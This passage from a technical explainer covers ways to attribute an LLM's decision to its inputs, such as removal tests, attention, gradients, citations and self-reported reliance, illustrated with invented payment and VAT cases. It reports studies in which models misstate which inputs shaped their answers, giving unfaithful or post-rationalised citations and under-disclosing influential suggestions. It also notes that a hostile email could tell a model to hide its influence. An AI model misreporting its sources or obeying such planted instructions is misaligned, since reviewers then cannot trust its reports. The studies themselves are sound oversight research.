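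A *gradient* score measures how steeply the reply's probability changes with very small changes to the numbers that represent an input's tokens. The Taylor series above starts with the same kind of slope, but here the slope describes changes to the tokens' representations.

Both scores take little compute because they cover all 317 inputs at once. Attention takes one pass through the model, and the software can record the weights while the model writes its reply. Gradients take one pass forward and one back. But the investigator needs the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to a model generally don't provide.

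Gradients and attention weights also measure something different from removal. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while deleting an email is a large one. Attention shows where the model takes information from, but the answer may not depend on that information. The model can also copy a fact from an email into its processing of a later token, then attend to that token instead of the email. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a method that follows such routes by multiplying the attention weights layer by layer, but it worked less well than the simple average. Attention weights are never negative, and the usual gradient score is the length of the gradient, so neither shows whether a document made "hold" more or less likely.

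How closely attention scores match the effects of removing inputs varies from model to model. In the 2024 tests of ContextCite, attention came close to that method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between larger models. Attention did surprisingly well at finding the inputs with the biggest leave-one-out effects for Qwen 2.5 72B, scoring about 10 points higher on their accuracy measure than it did for Llama 3.1 70B. Attention scores that worked on one model may not work on another, so it is safer to compare them with real removals on a sample of cases first.

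Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combined one large removal with gradients in a method called MIRAGE. It first finds the tokens in the reply that depend on the documents, by comparing the model's probabilities for each token with and without the whole context:

context sensitivity of a token = KL divergence of the probabilities with the context from those without it

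In the payment case, the probabilities of "hold" and "release" are 0.90 and 0.10 with the documents, and 0.10 and 0.90 without them. The sensitivity is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or 1.76. For each token whose sensitivity stands out, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have generated without the documents, here "release". It then calculates the gradient of p(hold) − p(release) with respect to every token in the context, keeps the tokens with the largest gradients (the top 3 or the top 5%), and cites the documents that contain them.

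The contrast with "release" makes the score more relevant to the decision than a gradient for the whole reply. It also stops MIRAGE from attributing the decision to documents that had no effect on it. If the model had received only E and A, "hold" would have stayed at 0.10 with or without them, so the sensitivity would have been zero.

In a test across five languages, MIRAGE matched an average of 79.0% to 86.7% of human labels, depending on its settings. The best setting needed 142 labelled examples to choose a cutoff. A rival system that checked whether each document implied the answer reached 84.2%, using machine translation and a separate model of 11 billion parameters. However, the labels recorded whether a document supported the answer, so these figures don't show how well MIRAGE predicts the effect of removing a document. The models whose answers MIRAGE traced had at most about 7 billion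 parameters. Qi and colleagues also warn that MIRAGE can cite several documents that repeat the same information. In the payment case, that could be an advantage, because a reviewer would want to see both the email and the invoice.

### A 2026 comparison on long conversations

All these methods treat the context as a flat collection of text, but an agent's context also contains its own earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim rests on an earlier message in which the assistant decided that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason and a field in the booking record. A single attribution pass gave the highest score to the booking's cancellation confirmation, which doesn't mention insurance.

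To measure the problem, the researchers labelled where the information in thousands of statements came from. One of their tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on conversations with a median of 77 sentences. ContextCite ran the model 64 times for each attribution and found 41.6% of the outside sources, meaning the user and system messages where the information originated. Two faster methods found more. AttnTrace, which averages attention over 30 passes on random parts of the context, found 56.0%. Semantic retrieval, which ranks sentences by how similar their meaning is to the statement and doesn't run the model, found 59.3%. Other results in the paper are slightly lower for all three methods but rank them in the same order. ContextCite took 9.5 seconds per statement, AttnTrace about 3 and semantic retrieval about 0.05.

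Tang and colleagues suggest that ContextCite did worse because 64 removals can't determine 77 weights, so LASSO keeps only a few. That is probably part of the explanation, but ContextCite worked on the Antarctica example with even fewer removals per sentence. The labels may matter as much. Language models produced them, with some human checks, and they record where information came from, whether or not removing it would change the answer. If the assistant has already restated a fact in its own words, deleting the customer's original message may make no difference. A low score for that message would then be correct, even though it counts as a miss.

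The scorers that needed less compute also had a weakness. ContextCite scored 38.6 out of 100 and plain attention 39.5 at identifying which message depended directly on which, while AttnTrace and semantic retrieval scored about 27. AttnTrace and semantic retrieval were better at finding distant sources but worse at showing how the information had travelled.

The Tokengeist method finds the messages that a statement depended on. If any of them are the assistant's own, it traces what those depended on in turn, until it reaches messages from the user or the system. It automatically links each database result to the request that produced it. In the same conversations, Tokengeist raised the share of outside sources that ContextCite found from 41.6% to 85.7%. With plain attention, the share rose from about 35% to 94%, and the time per statement rose from 0.2 to roughly 0.6 seconds.

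The method can also trace a closed model's conversation by having an open model read the transcript. Tang and colleagues did this with conversations from GPT-4.1, and the scorers ranked in the same order as when open models traced their own replies. Because the attention weights come from the open model, they can help decide what to test but can't establish what caused the closed model's answer.

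For a payment agent, the trace would be a good way to choose what to remove. Suppose the agent reads the ledger early on, writes "the new account differs from the one we used before", and decides to hold the payment ten messages later. Deleting only the ledger rows would leave that note in place, which could hide the rows' effect. The investigator could follow the trace from the decision to the note and from the note to the ledger, then either delete the note and the ledger rows together, or delete the rows and let the agent write its later messages again.

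## When the model already knew what the input says

Tracing a decision back to the ledger works because the old account number appears there and nowhere in the model's training data. Many other facts do appear in the training data. *Knowledge in the weights* (the model's parameters) is what the model learned in training and can use without any input. Deleting a document from the context doesn't remove this knowledge, so it contributes to every run of a removal test.

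In a second invented case, a UK supplier's invoice charges value added tax (VAT) at 17.5%, and an attached notice from the tax authority gives the standard rate as 20%. The model must answer "accept" or "query".

| Inputs delivered | Probability of "query" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Notice | 0.10 |
| Invoice | 0.95 |
| Invoice and notice | 0.96 |

Deleting the notice lowers "query" by only 0.01, although the notice states one of the two numbers that decide the case. The payment history T has the same role in the payment case, yet deleting it lowers "hold" by 0.80. The model already knows the tax rate, which is public, but it can get a supplier's account number only from the inputs, unless the company has trained the model on its own records.

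The model's knowledge of the rate acts as a second copy of the notice that is always present. An investigator can delete both email E and invoice A, but to remove both copies of the notice, they would have to compare the model with one that never learned the rate. Worledge and colleagues distinguish between testing what the model would answer without the source in its context and testing what a model trained without the source would answer. A company that rents a model can run only the first test.

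Dividing the credit with Shapley values doesn't solve the problem, because they divide only the difference between the result with all the inputs and the result with none. The notice gets 0.005 and the VAT invoice 0.855, so the invoice gets nearly all the credit for a comparison that also needed the tax rate.

### Running the model with no inputs

To test whether the model already knew what an input says, it is better to ask it for the deciding fact as well as for a decision with no inputs. In the VAT case, that fact is the standard UK rate of VAT. If the model replies "20%" in nearly every run, it can supply the rate without the notice. Its decision with no inputs, "accept", does not reveal this knowledge, because knowing the rate affects the decision only when there is an invoice to compare with it.

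When the model gives the same answer with no inputs, the inputs were not necessary for that answer, but this doesn't prove that the answer came from knowledge. In the payment case, the model answers "release" with probability 0.90 when it has no documents. It has no information about the supplier, so this probability reflects only its general tendency to answer "release". Guessing causes a similar problem in multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time. The answer to an open question about a number is much harder to guess.

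A model may know a fact but fail to state it, because recall depends on how the question is worded. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) tested whether models could recall names from Wikipedia by asking for each name in three ways, and counted a name as known if any of them worked. An investigator can likewise ask for the tax rate in several ways. If a model gives a supplier's private account number without seeing any of the inputs, the number must have reached it some other way, perhaps through standing instructions or training on past payments.

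### The same model before and after training

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, a July 2026 study from Aalto University in Finland, avoids having to delete a model's knowledge by adding knowledge instead. The researchers trained three open models on cybersecurity documents and compared each one before and after training. With no context, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly before training and 76.6% afterwards. Qwen3 8B rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

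The dataset has 1,987 questions, each with six relevant passages. Three come from the training documents and three from a collection kept out of training. GPT-4o joined the six into one document and kept a label on each. The researchers tested three methods that remove text, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, and also TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the reply and the context.

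Two of the measures use the model before training. They take the k passages that a method ranks highest and compare the share of correct answers under different conditions:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all six − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all six − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all six − accuracy with none)

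A third measure, consistency, compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after training. It gives most weight to the top places and is close to 1 when the rankings match. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with k = 1:

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
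| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

TracLLM looks best at finding the passages that matter, but the Llama scores appear to be based on very few answers. For k from 1 to 3, the three removal methods have 18 sufficiency and necessity scores, and all 18 are eighths rounded to two decimals (0.38 is 3/8 and 0.75 is 6/8). We would expect this if the six passages together added a net eight correct answers, because that gain is the divisor in both formulas. One answer would then move a score by 0.125, and TracLLM's lead over ContextCite on necessity would come from three answers.

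The study doesn't give the counts, so this is an inference from the rounding. TokenShapley's scores don't fit the pattern. If the Llama scores cover all 1,987 questions, a net gain of eight is 0.4 percentage points, so the passages hardly helped the untrained model. If they cover fewer questions, the sample is small. The scores for Qwen3 8B fit a net gain of about 43 answers, so they are probably steadier.

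Consistency was low, between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so some methods' rankings after training had little relation to their rankings before it. The researchers consider this a flaw in the methods, since a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. But a removal method should change its ranking if training has made some passages unnecessary. The scores of all three removal methods also shifted downwards after training, as they should when a model depends less on its context.

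Last, the researchers tested whether the scores could distinguish passages in the training documents from other passages. They reasoned that removing a passage should have little effect if the model already knows its contents. With AttriBoT, for example, they labelled a passage as new to the model if it received at least one sixth of the total positive score. Random labels would be right half the time. The best method, TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, scored 0.52, and other cutoffs did no better.

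That result is less damaging than it looks, because the test keeps only questions that the trained model answers correctly without any passages. Removing either kind of passage should make little difference to those answers. The study also defines the test so that the training set includes the questions and answers. If the model learned the answers directly, it needed none of the six passages. The labels record whether a passage was in the training documents, not whether the model used it. The test gives good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a fact came from training, but it doesn't show that the methods mismeasure the effect of removing a passage.

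### Comparing internal states with and without the document

Another approach looks for signs of memory inside the model. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, start from the problem that a reply can match a document perfectly even if the model produced it from memory. Their method runs the model with and without the document and records its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token in selected layers. For each layer, they calculate:

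shift = (state with the document − state without it) · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The list v is the direction in which the differences vary most across 100 sample passages. The dot product gives one number per layer, and a simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 250 Wikipedia passages each. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The results ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, with an average of 0.836. Measures based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored only 0.55 to 0.60.

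Yu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not show where a particular answer came from. An input document may also have been in the training data, and a new document may resemble something the model memorized. The method detects an average difference between two groups of documents, so an auditor can't use it to show that the model took the VAT rate from memory in a particular case.

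The accuracy figures are also doubtful, because the two groups of passages differ in age. The passages labelled as training data date from before 20 March 2017 and the others from after 1 February 2018. The nine models came out in 2024, so they very probably trained on Wikipedia text from both periods. Das, Zhang and Tramèr examined the same benchmark in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), though they describe a wider gap between the dates. Using only the words in each passage, and no language model, a classifier identified 94.7% of the older passages while wrongly including 5% of the newer ones. On a second benchmark, made of book extracts, a similar classifier scored 0.914, and Yu and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.97 for the same kind of task as in their main test.

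Yu and colleagues checked that their signal survives when the passages cover similar topics, but matching topics doesn't remove differences in date. On a third benchmark, MIMIR, their method's score fell to between 0.485 and 0.552. They attribute this to the two groups of passages coming from different collections of text. However, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MIMIR, describes taking the outside passages from the test portion of the same collection, and *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MIMIR in the same way. One plausible explanation is that the method failed because the two groups no longer differed in date. Another is that the groups overlap too much, since on average more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in MIMIR's outside Wikipedia passages also occur in the training data.

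Wang and colleagues built a fairer test by stopping a model partway through its shuffled training data and comparing texts it had been trained on with texts that came later. None of six published methods for detecting training data did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The method from *The Attribution Blind Spot* was not among the six, and it would need a similar test before anyone could rely on its accuracy.

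Brink and colleagues have more direct evidence about the source of an answer, because they built cases where only one source was available. If a model could recall a name, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to use memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. A classifier trained on the internal states of three small models scored up to 0.96 out of 1 at telling the two cases apart. Classifiers given only the passage text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

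They then gave the models questions that they could answer from either memory or the passage. The classifier attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. Nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the figure is reliable only if a classifier trained on cases with one possible source still works when there are two. If it does, the model in the VAT case may well read the rate from the notice, even though it would have given the same answer without the notice.

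### Whether a low score is correct or misleading

On one view, which fits the contributive aim of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the notice's score of 0.01 is correct, because a high score would lead an engineer to expect a different decision if the attachment failed to arrive.

The Aalto researchers think such a score is misleading. Their example is a documentation passage that correctly says a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis tool. The model may already have learned this in training, so the passage gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would lose the evidence for the answer. A reviewer of the VAT invoice has the same problem, because without the notice they have only the model's output to support the 20% rate.

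The engineer needs contributive attribution, which measures whether the notice changed the decision, while the reviewer needs corroborative attribution, which identifies the documents that support it. The notice supports the decision but did not change it, and one score can't show both. Raising the notice's score to keep it in the reviewer's evidence would mislead the engineer about whether it changed the decision. It is better to leave the removal score as it is and choose the reviewer's documents by whether they support the decision.

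It is also worth continuing to send the notice because tax rates change and the model's knowledge may be out of date. An investigator can test this by changing the rate in the notice to 17.5%, which matches the invoice. If "query" falls from 0.96 to about 0.10, the model follows the notice when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Brink and colleagues warn that this kind of test shows which source a model follows when the two disagree, and that it may use a different source when they agree. A company preparing for a new tax rate, though, needs to know what happens when they disagree. If "query" stays near 0.96, the model is likely to query correct invoices after the next rate change, even when it is given the new notice.

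## Asking the model which inputs it used

The easiest way to find out whether a model took the VAT rate from the notice or from memory is to ask it. Many systems routinely do something similar by having the model name its sources as it answers. This takes almost no extra compute, and one reply can cover hundreds of inputs, but the model generates the reply like any other text, and it can be wrong.

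### Citations, reliance statements and reasoning traces

A *citation* is a pointer to a document, placed beside a claim. A *reliance statement* is the model's own statement of what its answer depended on, such as "relied on: payment history". A *reasoning trace* is the text that some models write before they answer, which may mention documents. A system may show any of these, and people easily mistake them for records of which inputs the model used.

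A database log records which queries ran, because software writes an entry whenever one runs, but a model usually writes a citation because it was instructed to. The prompt for the pilot of *EvidenT* (2026), an enterprise assistant, includes an instruction to cite the web address of the documents "used in your response", which leaves the model to decide which ones those were. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the model writes each statement before its citation, so the citation is a prediction of which source fits a sentence that already exists.

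### Accurate as support, wrong as a cause

Suppose the model receives all three inputs in the payment case and replies, "Hold. The invoice gives a new account number", with a citation to invoice A. The citation is correct as corroborative attribution, because the invoice does give that number. But a reviewer may also read it as contributive attribution, meaning that the model held the payment because of the invoice. That reading is wrong. Email E gives the same number, so deleting the invoice leaves the probability of "hold" at 0.90.

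*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on the document. The paper found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. It calls it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from prior knowledge and then cites a document that supports the answer.

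In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily they could change which passage a model cites. The model answered questions from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four words of a sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

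On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 145 of 1,123 cases, or 13%. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved in 2.9%. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better, although the study was too small to rule out a change of less than about seven percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan call these citations unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The test shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but the model may still have used the Ledger article to answer.

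*Cited but Unused* tests whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory. The researchers changed a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they concluded that it had answered from memory. Across six small models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims. The four largest of these models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

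The size of the edit affects these rates. For one model, changing dates by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and changing them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, probably because the model rejected implausible dates.

The paper also reports that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. It attributes this to the model choosing citations that agree with its answer. That explanation doesn't fit the test well, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. For one model, none of the 35 passages cited for answers from memory contained the number in the answer, so comparing the digits would have caught all 35. In ordinary use, though, the documents are unedited. A model that has memorised the VAT rate can cite a notice that gives it as 20%, and checking whether the notice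 supports the answer won't show that the model would have given the same answer without it.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone, so researchers have to look inside the model. That is true if "used" means that the model's internal processing drew on a document, but rerunning the model without that document can still show whether the decision depended on it.

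### Citation checks on business documents

Systems for business documents mostly check citations, which is easier than checking whether an answer depended on the cited inputs. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax system that requires a citation in every paragraph, checks that the citations are present and correctly formatted, and regenerates answers that fail. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for enterprise finance, every system scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for citations in business briefs, but the benchmark did not evaluate whether the briefs were accurate.

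Citations are also harder to check in financial tables than in prose, because the same number can appear in several places. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) therefore judges a cited cell by its role, including the measure, company and period it refers to, and checks separately whether the answer's number is right. If a ledger lists 4,000 for both March and June, a citation to March doesn't support a claim about June. A citation can also be too broad to help. *CiteVQA* (2026) asks models to mark their evidence on PDF pages, and its instructions require them to mark a complete table rather than a single row. If a model cited the whole payment history this way, the reviewer would still have to find the old account number in it.

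Business documents often quote one another, so a model can also cite a document it never read. In a small pilot reported in *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026), one reviewer labeled 33 citations. In 20 of them, the system had credited a document it never retrieved, and all or part of the claim had come from another text. A payment model could likewise read about an invoice in an email and cite the invoice even though the file failed to open.

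*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a paper on sustainable finance, defines a faithful citation more strictly. The citation must point to a retrieved document that supports the statement and that the model actually used to write it. The anti-money-laundering system built by Torres and colleagues comes closest to testing the last condition, because it reruns the model without the evidence the model cited.

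### Testing reliance statements against reruns

The CREDIT study by Zhou and colleagues, from October 2026, asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then checked these lines against reruns. In the main test, the information was a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They ran the model four times without the suggestion and applied this rule:

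- The suggestion is influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, and at most one of the four reruns gives that answer.
- It is not influential if the model did not give the suggested answer, or if three or four reruns give it anyway.
- If the model gave the suggested answer and exactly two reruns do too, the case is left out.

An auditor could apply the same cutoffs to a decision. Without the payment history T, the probability of "hold" is 0.10, so an auditor using four reruns would label T influential about 95% of the time and wrongly label it not influential 0.4% of the time. The rule works less well for moderate effects. If removing a document lowered the probability of "hold" from 0.90 to 0.50, the two labels would be equally likely, at 31% each, and the remaining cases would go unscored.

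To score the models, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions that the model credits + share of non-influential suggestions that it does not credit)

A model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.50, as does one that never does. Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions, each with one correct and one wrong suggestion, and scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These are six of them:

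| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

When a suggestion changed the answer, nine of the eleven models disclosed it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini disclosed more, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. The suggestion changed only 270 of GPT-5.5's roughly 3,400 answers, so its disclosure rates imply that about one in six of the suggestions it credited had changed its answer. When it didn't credit the suggestion, the suggestion had still changed the answer about 5% of the time, compared with 8% overall.

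### Training the statement

Zhou and colleagues first trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final statement stayed at 0.50. Most of the training examples with influential suggestions still ended in "none", which might have taught the model to deny the influence, so they repeated the training without training the model on that last line. The scores barely changed, at 0.73 and 0.50. A reader who sees only the final statement would therefore miss what the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

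They then collected each model's own answers, labelled them with the four-rerun rule, and trained the model on them after replacing only the final statement, naming the information if it had influenced the answer and writing "none" otherwise. After this training, four open models scored 0.85 to 0.90 on 105 trivia questions and 0.79 to 0.81 on the larger set that the frontier models answered, which is the fairer comparison.

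Part of that score is easy to get. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scored 0.76 to 0.89 overall for the three main models, because a model seldom adopts a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it. Influence is harder to judge when the answer and suggestion agree, because the model might have given that answer anyway. In these cases the rule scores 0.50, while the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75 on the larger set.

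Trained models can still misreport which inputs they used. When asked how many houses a game of Monopoly has, with "32" as the suggestion, trained Qwen3-8B answered 32 and said it would not have done so without the suggestion, but it had answered 32 in all four reruns. In another case, the question was whom Ramón Mercader assassinated, and text supplied with it falsely marked Fidel Castro, rather than Leon Trotsky, as the verified answer. The model credited that text in its reasoning but wrote "none" in its final statement.

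The tests consist mostly of short factual questions with one piece of information each. On questions with two conflicting pieces, the three main models scored 0.75 to 0.79. When another AI's answer was the influential piece, the two trained Qwen3 models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. That is a concern for systems like Shuster and colleagues' fraud assistant, where the last agent relies on another agent's report. Training on several kinds of information also matters, since Qwen3-8B's score for crediting search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53 after training only on user suggestions.

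The labels are also limited for a payment folder because they come from removing one piece at a time. In the payment case, the statement labeled correct would name only T. A model trained on such labels would learn to leave out both the email and the invoice, even though the decision needs at least one of them.

### How a model produces its report

A model's statement about which inputs it used can often be wrong, so it helps to know how the model produces it. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) studied this in four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reported whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

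The researchers edited the stored internal results that a model draws on as it writes, after it had answered but before they asked about the source. This let them test three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Edit to the stored results | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereads the document | Remove or replace the document's results and keep those of the question and answer | No report changed in any model |
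| The model checks the answer against its own knowledge | Copy the question-and-answer results from a run with the same words but a different document | Every report matched the run that supplied the results |
| The model reads a trace left while it was answering | The same copying, and in two models a shift along a direction that separates the two kinds of run | Every report matched after copying, and 98.9% to 100% reversed after the strongest shift |

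For example, a model answered "Paris" after reading an irrelevant sentence and would have said the answer came from its own knowledge. When the researchers gave it the stored results from a run in which the document named Paris, it said the answer came from the document, even though its own document, question and answer had not changed. The report therefore depends on a trace of the earlier processing, although rereading and knowledge may still have helped to form that trace.

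These results don't show that the report is accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and report. They also acknowledge that the trace might record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. The distinction between availability and use matters here because each model could already answer correctly without the documents. With the document "The capital of France is Paris", the expected report was "document", although the model would have answered "Paris" anyway. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, that report would be a false attribution.

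An auditor should ask within the complete stored conversation, because resending it to the same model should rebuild nearly the same internal results. In a new chat containing only the decision, the model would lack those results and have to guess which inputs it used.

### Training citations by removing the cited text

Chuang and colleagues apply removal tests to citations. For a statement r, a full context C and a set of cited passages, they calculate:

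necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without the cited passages)

sufficiency = log p(r | cited passages only) − log p(r | C)

The reward for a citation is the sum of the two. If r is the decision "hold", the payment case gives these rewards:

| Documents cited | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 0 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Payment history | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Email and invoice | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
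| Invoice and payment history | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| All three | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The reward rules out citing only the invoice, which is misleading, and favours citing both mismatched documents. But citing everything earns the same reward as citing those two. The researchers therefore limited citation length and, during training, lengthened some lower-scoring citations so that the model would not simply learn to cite more.

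For each statement, an 8-billion-parameter model proposed up to ten citations, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. The researchers also trained the model to prefer such citations. Together, these steps raised its citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o calculated that score by judging whether the cited text supported each statement, so the gain is in how well the citations corroborate the statements, even though the training relied on removing text.

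*Cited but Unused* provides some evidence about causes. It tested whether versions of the two measures could distinguish between claims taken from the passages and claims made from memory. Sufficiency averaged 0.67 and necessity 0.59 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. The measures were not designed for that task, but the low scores are a reason to keep testing citations after such training.

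### Using a self-report to choose what to remove

A self-report is most useful when there are too many inputs to test separately and the investigator can still rerun the model. In the folder of 317 inputs, removing each one separately would take 88 hours at 100 runs per condition and ten seconds a run. If the model names three inputs, the investigator can run it on the full context, with all three removed, with only those three, and with each of the three removed separately. These six conditions would take 100 minutes, so the investigator would lose less than two hours if the model named the wrong inputs.

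If "hold" stays at 0.90 when the investigator removes all the named inputs together, the decision doesn't depend on that set, and the next step is to look for other documents with the same information.

An input missing from the model's answer still needs testing if it could plausibly have affected the decision. Most of the frontier models left out most of the suggestions that had changed their answers, and a hostile email could include an instruction not to mention it. If nobody can rerun the model, a reviewer can still use its citations to find the relevant passages and check the account numbers, but has no good evidence of what caused the decision.

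## When a missing input makes an answer look like a model error

Removal tests and self-reports cover only the inputs the model received. If a document that would have changed the answer never reached the model, a reviewer who finds it in the original folder will think the model carelessly overlooked it.

In another invented variant of the payment case, email E contains only the words "invoice attached", so the new account number appears only in invoice A. Somebody printed and scanned the invoice, so the PDF is just a picture of a page. The conversion software finds no text and passes on an empty result. The model receives E and the payment history T and answers "release", and the money goes to a fraudster. A manager then opens the PDF, reads the new number and reports that the model missed an obvious mismatch.

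Removal tests can't show that the manager is wrong. The probability of "hold" is 0.10 with E and T delivered, and it stays at 0.10 when either or both are removed. Each delivered input therefore has a removal score and a Shapley value of zero. The invoice has no score, because an investigator can't remove a document that wasn't delivered.

### How inputs go missing

A scan contains no text unless somebody has run optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. Extraction software may return an empty result without reporting an error, because some PDFs are meant to contain only pictures. A model that accepts images could read the scan directly, but only if the system sends it the image. As a quick check, the manager can search the PDF for a word that is visible on the page. If the search finds nothing, the extraction software probably found nothing either.

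Some files never reach extraction. An attachment reader built for PDF and Word files may skip a phone photo, a password-protected archive or anything above its size limit. Depending on how its programmers set it up, it may stop with an error, insert a notice or continue with the remaining files.

Long email threads and reports lose material when software cuts them to fit a limit or splits them into passages for searching. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked what platform a company called Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The software had split the document just after the sentence that described an online booking platform. The model received the next sentence, which mentioned only "this user-friendly platform", and replied that the platform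 was not specified. Anyone with the full document would mark that answer wrong, although it fairly described the passage the model received.

Spreadsheets can lose whole sheets. In pandas, the standard function for reading Excel files loads only the first sheet unless the programmer asks for others. A supplier's bank details may also sit on a hidden sheet, which an export of the visible sheets leaves out. The reverse can happen too: the model reads a hidden sheet that the reviewer doesn't know about, and its decision to hold a payment looks baseless. (Differences between Office documents and what models receive from them are the subject of *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026).)

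When a collection is too big to send to the model whole, a search program picks the passages that best match the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a search finds everything the model needs. Each question depended on two to four facts spread over different news articles. The ten best-matching passages contained at least one of these facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. A payment decision that depends on comparing account numbers from two documents also needs every relevant fact to be found.

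Banerjee and colleagues also compared answers on 50 of the questions. GPT-5 got 60% right from the ten passages, and 86% when it received every needed article mixed with 20 irrelevant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 48% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 78%. The second condition also gave the models whole articles instead of passages, so missing facts may not explain the whole difference.

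A missing input is harder to spot when a permission filter removed it. Company search tools often return only the records that the requesting account can read, and the model's account may have access to fewer records than its manager's. The search usually gives no sign that it withheld anything, because even the existence of a file can be confidential. A manager who repeats the search from their own account will find the invoice and conclude that the search works.

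Ledgers also lag behind events. If the accounts team enters payments in the evening, a decision at ten in the morning is made without that day's entries, and a reviewer who opens the ledger a week later sees rows that did not exist at the time. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, built tasks on the records of a simulated food-delivery company that include a similar lag. When a member's card payment fails, the member keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract stays on the books until it is cancelled weeks later. In one task, agents in 24 failed runs inferred membership from the contract dates. They could have avoided the error by checking the billing history, which held the true status, but an agent with access only to the contracts would have had no way to avoid it.

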